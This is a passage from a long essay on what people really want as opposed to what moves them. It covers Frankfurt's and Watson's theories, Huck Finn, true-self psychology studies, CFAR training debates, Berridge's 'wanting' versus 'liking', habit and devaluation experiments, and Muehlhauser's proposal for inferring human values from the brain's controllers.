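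Watson instead tied a person's real wants to their evaluations. He separated what moves someone to act from what leads them to judge an action best in the circumstances. A mother bathing a screaming baby may feel a sudden urge to drown it, and a squash player who is losing badly may long to hit his opponent with the racket. Neither sees any value in doing so, however strong the urge. For Watson, people want, in the sense that matters, what they judge worth doing. A student deciding whether to study usually asks whether studying is worth it, not which of her desires she should act on. Her answer is a judgement about studying, so it doesn't start a series of desires about desires.

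But people can wholeheartedly do things that they judge second best. A woman may happily stay up until three to finish a novel, without feeling overpowered, while thinking that she would do better to go to bed. Watson conceded in 1987 that his earlier view had been too rationalistic about such cases. Frankfurt's theory accounts for them more easily, since someone can want a desire to move them to act without thinking that it is the best one to act on.

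Both theories have trouble with approval that someone else has manufactured. Alfred Mele imagined two equally talented philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works very long hours because nothing matters more to her than her work, while Beth prefers a more varied life. Their dean wants more publications, so he hires brainwashers who give Beth the same values as Ann while Beth sleeps. The next morning Beth reflects on her new devotion to work and approves of it wholeheartedly. She has the second-order volitions Frankfurt requires, and because the brainwashers also changed her evaluations, she judges the work worth doing, as Watson requires.

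Frankfurt accepted this result, holding that how a person came to identify with a desire makes no difference to whether it is theirs. Others want to add a condition about the desire's history. In 1991, John Christman proposed asking whether the person would have resisted the process that formed the desire if they had paid attention to it. Beth presumably would have. But plenty of teenagers would resist becoming the adults they are later glad to be, so the condition can give an earlier self too much say over a later one. Any such condition has to separate brainwashing from upbringing and education, and people's approval of their own upbringing can't do that, because the upbringing helped to produce the approval.

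### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is helping Jim escape from slavery, which he believes is stealing from Jim's owner. His conscience troubles him so much that he sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. When two armed men ask whether the man on his raft is white or black, he says white, then lets them believe there is smallpox on board so they will keep away. Afterwards he blames himself for being too weak to do what he thinks is right.

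If Watson is right, Huck wanted to report Jim, since that is what he judged he should do. Frankfurt's theory seems to give the same answer, because Huck wished that his conscience had moved him. His urge to protect Jim then has the same standing as the unwilling addict's craving. In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), Nomy Arpaly argued that this gets Huck badly wrong. During their time on the river, Huck has come to see Jim as a person like himself, with hopes and fears, although he never turns this into a moral belief. What he has noticed about Jim stops him from reporting him. He is responding to good reasons while believing that he is ignoring them, and Arpaly thinks he deserves credit for it. His explicit judgement is only one part of his mind, and in this case it is more confused than the part that responds to Jim.

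The account of wants as persistent steering supports Arpaly. Huck invents a story that suits the men's fears rather than simply freezing in front of them, and he would presumably have invented a different one if they had been doctors.

On Frankfurt's theory, Huck wants to help Jim only from a later scene onward, when he writes a letter revealing where Jim is, thinks about their time together, and tears up the letter with the words "All right, then, I'll go to hell". He still believes that helping Jim is wicked, but he now sides with his desire to do it. On Watson's original theory, he does not want to help Jim even then. Frankfurt's theory still does not account for the earlier scene with the canoe, in which Huck protected Jim at some risk to himself without approving of it.

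Real people may also reject an urge before they know what is behind it. In *CFAR Takeaways*, Andrew Critch describes working with people who said they could do nothing about some problem. He asked to talk to "that part" of them as if it were a person, and asked what it was worried about. They were often surprised that it had anything useful to say, and Critch found that the parts people didn't respect started to behave better once people respected them. He tried this with about 100 people and thought it failed with perhaps two, but he was judging his own successes without a comparison group, so the rate means little. The pattern does suggest one reason to prefer *considered* wants, which a person would still endorse after informed reflection, to whatever they approve of now.

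### Whose approval counts as the real self

Readers who side with Huck's sympathy against his conscience also think slavery was an abomination, so they may be calling the sympathy the real Huck because they approve of it. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) studied this tendency by asking people about someone's "true self", the deepest and most authentic part of that person.

In the first study, roughly 130 participants read about people who were different from them in almost every way and whose behaviour had changed, for instance as a father or a boyfriend. The changes were morally good, morally bad or neutral. Participants chose whether the new behaviour reflected the person's true self or only a surface self, and rated how far it reflected the true self. They attributed good changes to the true self much more than bad changes. The moral direction of the change accounted for about 39% of the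 variation in the choices and 33% of the variation in the ratings.

The second study, with about 200 participants, used changes that liberals and conservatives judge differently. Both groups saw more of the true self in changes towards their own political values. The effect was small, explaining about 4% of the variation (confidence interval 0 to 11%). A third study examined conflicts within one person, such as a Christian man who believes that homosexuality is wrong but is attracted to other men. Observers again tended to see either the feeling or the belief as the true self, depending on which they approved of.

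*Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (Lee and Feldman, 2025) repeated the first two studies in a preregistered replication with 803 Americans. Whether a change was good or bad explained 20% of the variation in choices and 22% in ratings, about half to two-thirds as much as in the original. The political effect was much larger than in the original, at 35%. One possible reason is that the original made everyone choose between "liberal" and "conservative", while the replication also let people call themselves independent or something else, which Lee and Feldman expected to reduce noise. They also changed the rating scale, so the two political figures are not strictly comparable. They did not repeat the third study, which bears most directly on impulses.

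An observer's approval could be reasonable evidence rather than bias. Most parents do care about their children, so someone who hears that a neglectful father has become attentive has some grounds for thinking he cared all along. But this reasoning can't justify the political results, because liberals and conservatives were judging the same strangers, who can't all be both liberal and conservative at heart.

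The findings are a reason for caution about arguments that rely on our reactions to imaginary people. Most of us side with the unwilling addict's wish to abstain, but that may be because we think abstaining is good for him. We can test this by changing the content of Huck's case and keeping its structure. Suppose a man sincerely believes in racial equality but feels an urge to avoid his black neighbours. Many people who credit Huck with his sympathy would say that the belief, rather than the urge, represents who this man really is, although in both cases a feeling opposes a conviction. Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder proposed a more consistent rule in 1999, under which an attitude reflects on someone to the extent that it is integrated with the rest of their psychology. By that rule, the man's prejudice may reflect on him as much as Huck's sympathy reflects on Huck. That conclusion is uncomfortable,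 but the rule doesn't depend on which attitudes we like. A designer deciding which of a user's conflicting motives an app should serve would need a similar rule to avoid serving the designer's own preferences.

### Joe and Sheila

People also approve of goals that hardly motivate them. Anna Salamon, a co-founder of CFAR, gave the example in 2012 of a student called Joe, who studies long hours and prides himself on his drive to make something of himself. At his desk, though, he often gazes out of the window, draws in the margins, or reads without taking anything in. Someone who thought it would help him sent him a link about which degrees lead to the highest lifetime earnings, but he hasn't read it. This makes it unclear whether he really cares about making something of himself.

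Salamon compared wants with beliefs. An atheist who doesn't believe in ghosts may still get nervous in a haunted house, because what people expect can differ from what they tell themselves they believe. She likewise distinguished *urges*, concrete emotional pulls such as the appeal of a hot cup of cocoa, from *goals*, what people tell themselves they are aiming for when they think and plan in words. Her goals are professed goals in the sense used here. She thought they could drift far from anything a person does, because having a goal can be rewarding in itself. Someone who writes "send thank-you notes" on a list feels some relief without sending any.

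Her other main example, Sheila, insists that she wants a job but isn't trying very hard to find one. She owes money to many of her friends and keeps borrowing from them to get through each month, which gives her a reason to profess the goal strongly, even to herself. If her friends forgave the debts and offered to support her, she might stop mentioning a job. Offering her a job would also test whether she wants one. If she took it gladly, she had wanted a job all along and was bad at looking.

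Salamon thought that her community was too quick to explain gaps between people's professed goals and their actions as status-seeking or a lack of real care about the goals. Her less cynical explanation was that human brains are bad at linking effective actions to goals, and sometimes reward people for doing things that merely seem related to the goal. For example, Joe gets some of the satisfaction of ambition from sitting at his desk.

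She argued that failing to act on an ideal therefore does not show that it is fake. People are as bad at researching hospitals for themselves as for their parents. Nobody concludes from this that they don't care whether they live, so the same neglect can't show that they don't care about their parents. They would run from a tiger, and might well fight one to defend their parents, because in those cases the goal is directly linked to an urge.

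Inaction is still some evidence of what a person wants, though the argument shows that it is weak. Everyone finds it hard to research hospitals, so Joe's failure to do it tells us little about how much he cares. It would tell us more if he managed dull, distant tasks well when they concerned his football team. The effort required matters too. A participant in the discussion of *CFAR Takeaways* said they often thought, "I could probably do it if I really wanted to", and then concluded from not doing it that the desire wasn't strong enough. Another participant suggested asking whether the answer would change if the thing were easier. Sometimes it did. The first participant would love to understand Japanese, but not enough to spend a year or more studying it. That looks like a real want outweighed by the effort required, whereas the link Joe left unread would have taken him five minutes.

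The endorsement account fits Joe's case easily but has trouble with Sheila's. Joe wants his ambition to move him, which is a second-order volition, so he counts as wanting to study. But Sheila might say with equal sincerity that she wishes she felt more eager to look for work. People can profess endorsement as easily as they profess goals, and for the same social reasons. Acting on an endorsement is one sign that it is more than talk. If Joe turned his desk away from the window or asked a friend to check on him each evening, his approval would be guiding his behavior, even if he never felt the urge to study.

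Salamon did not recommend giving up on goals and living by urges, and she had seen people she cared about harmed by trying it. She has an urge to drive a car that runs smoothly, but she never feels an urge to have it serviced. Without the goal of a well-maintained car, she would never get it serviced. She thought that with practice people could align their urges and goals, for example by picturing what a session of work should achieve until they felt drawn to it. This optimistic idea was behind much of CFAR's early training.

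### The argument over people who don't seem to want things

*CFAR Takeaways*, Raemon's notes from early 2024, suggests that the early instructors had underestimated the problem. CFAR's workshops cost about $4,000, yet even the attendees seemed to Critch to want surprisingly little, and what they did want was more incoherent than he had expected. His remark is unfinished in the notes, and Raemon guesses that he meant people "just didn't want things in the first place".

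In the discussion below the notes, a CFAR instructor who appears to be Salamon called this the key observation and said it should prompt a basic attempt to find out what people are like. Another participant doubted that it needed much explaining, replying that humans are mostly a kludge of impulses, some more coherent than others. In this participant's view, most people's wants are fairly basic and don't call for strategy, and many people find strategic thinking unpleasant. Other animals have even less agency, so it isn't strange that humans have only a little. People who start organisations to teach rationality are unusual, and they mistakenly expect everyone else to be like them. The participant was somewhat surprised, though, that people who had chosen to attend a workshop still didn't want things.

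The instructor replied by asking what the training is supposed to empower if trainees are a kludge of impulses. The instructor's main example was the high-school students, almost all of whom chose goals such as starting their homework earlier. They had been finishing it at the last minute and doing mathematics for fun in the meantime, which suggests that they did want something and left it out of the exercise. The instructor feared that training might help adults pursue borrowed goals and, worse, make them better at looking as if they care about things such as the dangers of AI.

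In *Eli's shortform feed*, Eli similarly suspects that many people who seem to act for the long-term future are using it as cover and do little to steer it. The suspicion came partly from Wei Dai's claim that almost nobody shows agency over long horizons. Wei Dai then confirmed that the claim included the communities most devoted to the idea.

The instructor did not accept that wanting so little is natural for humans. At eight, the instructor and some ordinary neighbourhood friends had visibly wanted things, the way a dog wants a bone. They changed the rules of a ball game so that younger children could enjoy it, and saved up for toys. Adults, too, seem to want more when camping for several days without phones, internet or work. The instructor also recalled long periods of burnout, when they used CFAR's own techniques to get things done while hardly wanting anything.

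These memories suggested a cycle in which people pursue a goal until it stops being compelling, then rest and grow bored until a better one appears. Modern professionals interrupt the cycle with caffeine and full working days, and they check how their thoughts will look to others. In the instructor's view, people's wants are mostly still there, but modern life gives them too little slack to recover.

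All of this is anecdote, as the instructor partly acknowledged, and most of it also fits the kludge view. A camping trip is full of immediate goals, such as lighting a fire before dark, and impulses can serve those well. The instructor also observed that almost anyone who badly needs a toilet becomes strategic about finding one, but the defender of the kludge view had never denied that people can act strategically when a want is strong and immediate. The two views differ over what happens after a long rest. If modern life suppresses wants, rested people should start to form distant and demanding aims as well as enjoy their dinner more, but nobody in the discussion had followed people to check.

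A third participant advised trainers to make sure trainees finish the course realising that they don't know what they want, or don't yet want anything but may later. In the meantime, trainees should gather resources, keep their options open, avoid irreversible harm, and work towards finding out what they want. Trainers should also teach them not to convince themselves too easily that they have succeeded.

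The reply was that this could backfire, for two reasons. If people discover their wants by pursuing them, making them doubt those wants may deprive them of the evidence. Their wants are also often underdetermined. Most people could probably be happy in many quite different careers if they picked one with decent conditions and committed to it, so there may be no fixed answer to work out. In that case, choosing helps to create the want, much as people in Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's hypothesis grow into goals that they first read into their own behaviour.

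### What training could strengthen

If people lack only the means of pursuing their wants, as Critch originally assumed, trainers should teach skills. He listed nineteen that a person needs to be generally competent, including numeracy, introspection and the ability to fall asleep. He described executive function as the ability to generate a missing impulse, and impulse control as the ability to override an existing one. On this view, an agent is someone who can make their impulses follow their goals. Critch was not optimistic about teaching all nineteen skills to people who had none, and hoped instead to find people who already had about seventeen and teach them the rest.

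If people are mostly a kludge of impulses, even that will help only the minority who have long-range wants that the skills can serve. Trainers could select for such people, and CFAR's price may have done this to some extent. For everyone else, trainers might at most be able to attach useful habits to existing impulses.

The instructor who may be Salamon came to think that the original method was "no good". Staff used to interview highly effective people, work out their mental steps, and turn these into procedures that anyone could follow on purpose, even for a goal they felt nothing about. The instructor compared this to teaching rules for manipulating symbols to someone who has never seen why 2 × 3 equals 3 × 2. Such a student gets the right answers but can't tell which mathematics is worth doing. The instructor therefore thought training should begin by removing whatever blocks wanting.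 In one exercise, people imagined dropping a goal and noticed whether any part of them objected. Once, while sitting at a desk "doing work", the instructor imagined stopping for the week and immediately felt that it would be terrible if there were no food at the coming workshop. Contacting the caterers was therefore a goal worth an hour's effort. The exercise resembles the button tests, but it is about the outcome rather than the desire.

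Keeping options open helps with almost any want a person might later have. But someone can spend years on it, and accumulating money or credentials is itself a goal that people readily absorb from their culture. If people discover their wants by pursuing them, trainers should encourage small experiments and honest reviews of how they went. Trainers have a heavier responsibility if people form their wants this way, because whatever they encourage someone to try and commit to may become what that person wants.

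CFAR sometimes produced commitment unintentionally. *Comment reply*, Salamon's account of why the organisation did not get further, describes a technique called internal double crux. A person holds a conversation between what they feel will happen and what they have concluded by explicit reasoning, until they reach a view that "all of yourself signs onto". In Frankfurt's terms, this would be a route to wholehearted endorsement. Salamon used it with someone she calls Bob, who had burnt out badly from earlier work on AI safety. After the session, Bob happily reported that he was no longer very worried. He went back to the same work and burnt out again about a year later. Salamon had several similar stories, and came to suspect that the technique often helped people talk themselves into things they had some other motive for believing. Unlike Beth, Bob agreed to the procedure and took part in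 it, but his approval may have been nearly as poor a guide to what he wanted.

Salamon also explains how such a technique could become prominent. CFAR kept or dropped classes based on whether instructors found them convincing and whether students liked them and seemed changed by them. It rarely checked whether the classes helped anyone make lasting progress on a problem outside the workshop. In workshops meant partly to recruit researchers, the technique became prominent largely because it often persuaded people to take the risks of AI seriously. Salamon says she sincerely believed she was helping people think, not trying to persuade them. She calls the whole account personal guesswork, and she still thinks the workshops gave many people real value.

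Leah, who taught at CFAR for a year, considered it a success when participants could stay curious about their conflicting desires instead of reasoning their way to the "right" choice and sticking to it no matter how much they disliked it. By that standard, Bob would have done better to leave the session still worried. CFAR replied that her description fits its current work "5 out of 10 maybe", and that it now puts more emphasis on being receptive to the world and on the information in people's tastes.

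## Whether the brain keeps wants and impulses apart

Whether someone addicted to heroin wants it depends on whether wants are persistent aims or endorsed pulls. Neuroscience might settle the matter if wants came from one part of the brain and impulses from another, because researchers could then find out which part had moved someone without first choosing between philosophical accounts. Two divisions look promising. One is between motivation and pleasure, and the other is between three ways of choosing an action.

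### "Wanting" without "liking"

In the 1980s most neuroscientists believed that dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells, produced the pleasure of food, drugs and sex. Kent Berridge tested this by watching rats' faces, because rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reports that rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in two brain regions involved in reward never ate, drank or pursued any reward of their own accord, but still licked their lips as usual when someone put a sweet solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food harder without any sign that they enjoyed it more. People with Parkinson's disease, who are short of dopamine, likewise rate the pleasantness of milkshakes normally even when they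 are apathetic about them.

Berridge calls the pleasure "liking" and the dopamine-driven motivation "wanting". He uses quotation marks because "wanting" is narrower than wanting in the ordinary sense. It is close to an impulse, because a cue that has regularly come before a reward, such as the smell of food, grabs attention and draws the animal or person towards it, sometimes without their noticing.

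In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) tested whether the pull is only a memory of past pleasure, using a cue that rats had only ever found disgusting. (This is Mike Robinson, not Terry Robinson, who co-wrote the review.) A metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and then a tube squirted water as salty as the Dead Sea into the rat's mouth. The rats learned to turn away from the lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. A second lever came before a squirt of sugar solution, and the rats approached and nibbled it. A third lever predicted nothing, and they ignored it.

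After at least 50 of these pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of severe salt shortage, a state these rats had never been in. The next day the salt lever came out again, this time without any salt. The rats went to it the first time it appeared, sniffed it, gnawed it, and pressed it over ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the other two levers as before. Once their salt levels had recovered, the rats lost most of their interest in the salt lever.

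The rats had only ever found that salt disgusting, so no memory of pleasure could have drawn them to the lever. Their brains must have combined what the lever predicted with what their bodies now needed. The experiment doesn't separate "wanting" from "liking", though, since over 80% of the rats also licked their lips towards the end of the lever's appearances. The dopamine studies are better evidence for that separation. The lever experiment does show how closely the pull attaches to the cue. Pressing the lever had never produced salt, so a rat just trying to get salt had no reason to gnaw on it.

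Terry Robinson and Berridge built a theory of addiction on "wanting" in 1993. In vulnerable people, repeated bouts of drug use make the dopamine system react more strongly to the drug and its cues, and this change can last for years. Since dopamine drives "wanting" and not "liking", these people feel stronger and stronger urges for a drug they may enjoy no more than before, or less. This would explain why people relapse months after withdrawal has ended. In one study that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for salt water or another for a dose of cocaine too small to feel. They said both buttons were worthless and often insisted they were trying them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

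The theory covers only some drug users. Only 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and many people who abuse drugs when young stop on their own in their thirties or forties. Researchers also disagree about whether addiction involves too much dopamine activity or too little. Terry Robinson and Berridge suggest that some brain scans show weak responses because the laboratory lacks the user's usual drug cues. Flight attendants who smoke, for example, typically don't crave a cigarette until a long flight is nearly over. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because its defenders can always blame a weak response on the setting.

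### How "wanting" differs from wanting an outcome

Holton and Berridge (2013), in *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice*, contrast addictive desire with a desire to see the Pyramids. Someone who learns that the Pyramids are closed for repairs, or not worth the trip, will usually lose interest. People addicted to a drug may still want it intensely even when they believe it is nasty, harmful and worthless, and expect no pleasure from it. Someone planning a holiday also weighs seeing the Pyramids against other things they want. According to Holton and Berridge, an addictive desire skips this step and works more like an intention, which leads to action unless the person stops it.

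Addictive desires are very hard to resist, but people can usually resist them, at least for a while. William James quoted a drunkard who said he would run past a firing cannon to reach a keg of rum. Holton and Berridge reply that real addicts would go round the cannon or wait for a lull, as smokers wait for their plane to land. Airline pilots and anaesthetists who face random drug tests, and would be dismissed for failing one, are remarkably good at giving up drugs.

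"Wanting" is neither simply a want nor simply an impulse. It rises suddenly in response to cues, as impulses do, but people driven by it pursue a drug as flexibly as they would anything else they wanted. It is also much narrower than wanting in general. A father who wants his children to be secure after his death is not responding to a cue, and he won't be there to enjoy the result. Berridge's division therefore shows that people can be strongly motivated to get something they don't enjoy, but it doesn't show whether they want it in the sense that matters to someone trying to help them.

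### Three ways of choosing an action

The other division comes from reinforcement learning theory. Dayan and Berridge (2014) explain its terms in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*. A *model-based* controller uses a map of what leads to what. A rat with such a controller has learned that the lever brings cheese and, separately, that cheese is good, and it combines the two when deciding whether to press. This is flexible but takes a lot of computation, because the possible futures branch at every step.

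A *model-free* controller stores only a running score for each action. After each press it can update the score with the rule

new score = old score + α × (reward − old score),

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of learning. If a piece of cheese counts as 1 and α is 0.2, the score for pressing goes from 0 to 0.2, then to 0.36, and after twenty presses it is about 0.99. Now suppose that someone poisons the cheese. The score stays at 0.99, because it contains no information about cheese, and it will fall only after the rat has pressed the lever and suffered for it.

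A *Pavlovian* controller makes an animal automatically approach things that predict something good and withdraw from things that predict something bad, whether or not the movement helps. Luke Muehlhauser (2012), in *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)*, quotes an example from a chapter by Dayan in which animals could not help approaching food, even though experimenters had arranged the enclosure so that the food moved away when they approached and came closer when they backed off.

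Wants might come from the model-based controller and impulses from the other two, since only the model-based controller represents an outcome and chooses actions because they lead to it. Testing this requires a way to tell which controller is at work.

### Testing for habit

The standard test is *outcome devaluation*, which Adams and Dickinson developed for rats. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes its steps.

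1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenters make the pellets unappealing. They let the rat eat until it is full, or give it an injection that makes it feel sick after eating them.
3. The rat returns to the lever, which now delivers nothing, so the rat can't learn anything new from pressing it.
4. If the rat presses less than it would for food it still likes, the experimenters conclude that it was pressing to get the food. If it keeps pressing, they call the pressing a habit.

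When the outcome of pressing a lever loses its value, rats press less after moderate training but keep pressing after long training. The usual explanation is that repetition gradually shifts control from a goal-directed system to a habit system, in which the sight of the lever triggers the press. Like blocking someone's usual road to work, this tests whether behaviour follows the outcome, but it changes the outcome's value rather than the route.

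Continued pressing after devaluation is weaker evidence of habit than the definition suggests. Terry Robinson and Berridge call the division into goals and habits "artificial and too simplistic". They object that modern habit researchers often define habits only by what they lack, and so classify any behavior that continues after devaluation as habit. A rat, or a drug user, might also persist because a cue sets off intense "wanting".

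### Trying to give people habits

In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues reported that the test worked on people. Their 31 participants pressed keys for M&Ms or corn chips when particular patterns appeared on a screen. One group trained for one day and the other for three. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant. The one-day group then pressed less for that snack, but the three-day group did not.

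de Wit and colleagues tried five times between 2011 and 2016 to produce habits by extra training, and failed each time. In the first experiment, 74 students pressed pedals to avoid electric shocks, with either 2 or 33 practice trials for each signal. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist. Participants cut their responses to that wrist's signal by 74% on average and to the other by 2%, and longer practice didn't make them significantly less flexible. A version with unpleasant noises and 72 people gave a similar result, as did a game with 43 people in which some coins lost their value. The last two experiments, with 64 people in New York and 51 in Amsterdam, closely followed Tricomi's procedure. In New York the three-day group had pressed the keys about 8,600 times each on average and the one-day group about 1,900 times, but both groups adjusted equally well when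 a snack lost its appeal.

Two later teams, led by Pool and by Gera, also found that extra training made no difference. But most of their participants kept pressing for the supposedly unwanted snack after either amount of training, so both teams concluded that one day had been enough to form a habit. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected that these people still wanted the snack. They might have stopped eating before they were full, planned to save their winnings for later, or thought that a high score would please the experimenters.

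Vázquez-Millán and colleagues therefore replaced the snacks with money. Of their 107 participants, 55 trained for one day and 52 for three, earning gold bars and diamonds. They then learned that one of the two would now cost them money. A statistical analysis classed 71 people as clearly adjusting their pressing. These included 40 of the 52 with long training but only 31 of the 55 with short training, the opposite of what habit theory predicts. Even the remaining 36 adjusted somewhat, and they tended to rate the devalued reward as less unpleasant than the others did. The researchers also reanalysed the snack data from Pool and Gera, and found that people whose liking for the snack had fallen less also changed their pressing less.

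The correlations behind this explanation are modest, between 0.20 and 0.32, and the team had not planned the reanalysis. Their prediction that everyone would fall into a single goal-directed group also failed. Announcing that gold now loses money may prompt people to think about their goals, as de Wit and colleagues suggested about their own coin game. Still, a different kind of test points to the same conclusion. In three preregistered experiments, *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) reversed the effect of a key press, so that pressing made a reward less likely. People with three days of extra training cut back on pressing as much as people with less training.

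Time pressure reveals habits. When people have to respond almost at once, they often give the response they have practised, but they give the right one if they have longer to prepare. Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, gave 60 people 600 milliseconds to press the key for a target on the screen. The targets followed a repeating twelve-step sequence, which people learned mostly without noticing. Sometimes two targets appeared together, one with an 80% chance of a reward and the other with a 20% chance, and in half of these trials the next target in the sequence was the one less likely to be rewarded. The sequence influenced people's choices more as they practised it. But even with so little time, they relied on it when it agreed with their goal and suppressed it when it didn't.

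These results do not show that people lack habits, since three days in a laboratory is much less practice than years with a phone. Some studies estimate that a third to a half of everyday behaviour is habitual. But the results do limit what habit can explain. Someone who opens an app before thinking about it could well be acting from habit. If they then scroll for an hour, they have plenty of time to remember the friend they meant to call, so habit in this strict sense is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

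The same difficulty affects Robbins and Everitt's habit theory of addiction, the main rival to Terry Robinson and Berridge's theory. *Does the Habit Theory of Addictions Extend to Disordered Gambling?* (2026) summarises the habit theory as the claim that addicts gradually lose goal-directed control and rely more and more on responses to cues. Holton and Berridge point out that habits take over when attention wanders, whereas an addict is in most danger when thinking about the drug. The habit theory does have clinical support. *Mapping affective pathways to compulsion* (2025) reports that goal-directed control is weaker in people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, alcohol use disorder, binge eating or gambling disorder. But de Wit and colleagues note that these patients may be worse at acting on goals without having stronger habits.

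### How separate the controllers are

The salt experiment doesn't fit the three-way division well. The rats' approach to the lever was Pavlovian, since it was automatic and got them nothing. A stored score would have kept them away, because every past experience of the lever had been bad. Dayan and Berridge conclude that Pavlovian reactions can be model-based too, because the rats' brains must have used information about *what* the lever predicted. If so, the two terms aren't alternatives, since "model-based" describes how the brain works out a value and "Pavlovian" describes how that value leads to movement.

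In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, compares this result with an experiment by Dickinson and Balleine that seems to contradict it. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets, then tested them when they were thirsty. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, unless they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty. Without that experience, they did not adjust a learned, supposedly goal-directed action to a new need, even though the rats in the salt experiment adjusted an automatic reaction at once.

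The same animal can ignore its current hunger level in one action and respond to it in another a few seconds later. Rats trained to press a lever while hungry kept pressing it when they were full, but seldom opened the flap to get the food. Byrnes thinks the delay before the reward explains much of this. Expecting food in the next moment triggers bodily reactions that depend on hunger, while expecting food several steps away mostly doesn't. He doubts that the standard categories reflect important divisions in the brain. In his view, researchers borrowed "model-based" and "model-free" from AI, where the distinction is important, and the distinction between Pavlovian responses and learned actions may matter more for the experimenter than for how the rat's brain works.

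Other recent work makes it harder to infer from behaviour which controller produced it. *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* (Robke, Arbab and colleagues, 2024) found that once rats had eaten their fill, a cue for food immediately triggered less dopamine release, although the rats had learned nothing new about the cue. A purely model-free signal would not have changed so soon. But the change need not involve planning either. The model in *Reward Bases* (2024) stores a separate score for each type of reward and weights it by the body's current state. If a lever has a salt score of 5, and the weight on salt goes from −1 to +1, the lever's value changes from −5 to +5 without any planning.

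Brain imaging gives the two-system picture some support. *Motivational control of habits* (2025) describes the usual view, in which planning depends on the prefrontal cortex and the caudate, while habits depend on a circuit that includes the neighbouring putamen. Johri, Kluen and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control*, report that activity in the putamen differs between the two kinds of control. However, a single network could also show different activity when it does different things, and researchers still need a behavioural test to decide which actions to label as habits. Wagner and colleagues cite recent findings that the two kinds of control are "neurally intertwined rather than cleanly separable". As of 2026, the two systems are useful descriptions of how people act, but researchers have not agreed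 on a boundary between them in the brain.

### Muehlhauser's hidden utility function

In 2012 Muehlhauser suggested that the three controllers might reveal what people value. People's choices are too inconsistent to fit a utility function, which is a consistent set of scores for outcomes. He proposed that this might be because all three controllers contribute to choice and each calculates value differently. If people would, on reflection, reject the values calculated by the model-free and Pavlovian controllers, the model-based controller might contain something like a utility function that the other two had hidden. An AI could then use that function for coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought further.

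Muehlhauser offered this proposal tentatively, saying that nobody yet knew how the three systems interact or whether the model-based one uses a coherent utility function. The strongest argument for the proposal is that all three systems might pursue the same ends by different methods. The simpler two would then add only errors, such as pressing a lever for poisoned cheese, so ignoring them would lose nothing of value.

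Yudkowsky was suspicious of this answer because keeping only the coherent part would conveniently make the problem much easier. He expected somebody to point out afterwards that "love and friendship were actually in the other two". He gave no evidence that they are, but a parent's response to a crying baby doesn't seem to begin with a calculation, and it would be strange to call it a mistake for that reason. One reader of the post said that the arithmetic part of their mind would happily kill a million people to save a million and ten, and that what stopped them felt more like automatic avoidance. The reader admitted that this was weak evidence because it came from introspection. Another reader worried that people get much of their fun from instinctive actions, so a world built to satisfy their plans might not be enjoyable to live in.

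Another objection is that the model-based system, which does the planning, must get its final goals from somewhere. One reader of the post, drawing on Byrnes's work, argued that only the Pavlovian system supplies value and that the planner merely learns to predict it. Byrnes's explanation of the salt experiment fits this. He thinks that innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem contain rules such as "if short of salt, salt is good", while the learning parts of the brain work out what is likely to happen. He gives the example of someone spell-checking a cover letter because the person they have a crush on won't date them until they get a proper job. The spell-check appeals to them only because it is a step towards the romance. If he is right, a planner without the simpler systems could still foresee the consequences of its actions, but it would not prefer any action over another.

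Muehlhauser could reply that an AI should keep the ends that the simpler systems supply and discard only their crude ways of pursuing them. For instance, it could keep a person's affection for a friend and ignore their habit of checking the phone. But then someone has to decide which reactions supply ends and which are errors, and they can't decide that just by knowing whether a reaction is "Pavlovian" or "model-free". Muehlhauser's own argument relied on what people would reject "upon reflection", so it sorted reactions by whether people endorse them, not by which part of the brain produces them.

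Knowing what is happening in someone's brain doesn't determine how to help them, as a commenter's example shows. Kelly can't stop thinking about pickle milkshakes, although she would find one disgusting. Someone who wanted to help could tell her so, remove the craving, change her sense of taste, look for a similar drink she would enjoy, or let her buy the milkshake and find out for herself. Even if a neuroscientist explained that she "wants" the milkshake but won't "like" it, she might still prefer to try it.

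## How far choices and self-reports reveal stable wants

No brain scan can yet separate wants from impulses, so anyone who needs to know what someone wants has to go by what the person does and says. The two often disagree. In *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, the psychologist Tom Stafford imagines someone who goes on about their love of classical music but whose Spotify account shows that they played Taylor Swift for 847 hours last year. Economists have traditionally trusted what people choose over what they say they like.

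### What a choice shows

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson set out to study demand without assuming anything about what goes on in people's heads. On his approach, a person reveals a preference for one thing over another by choosing it when they could have had the other. The main requirement is consistency. Someone who takes tea when coffee is available shouldn't take coffee on another day when tea is available. Later economists proved that if someone's choices are consistent enough, an observer can construct a utility function from them and use it to predict new choices.

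*Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice* (Edelman, 2021) explains why choices are attractive as evidence. They show in fine detail how each person wants to live, and they reflect what people settle on after weighing everything. People who are bad at describing themselves can make choices as easily as anyone else, and choices leave records, such as receipts and votes. If people know best about their own lives, relying on their choices also seems to be the only way to avoid imposing someone else's values on them. Yet Samuelson warned in the 1938 paper that his theory supported no conclusions about people's welfare.

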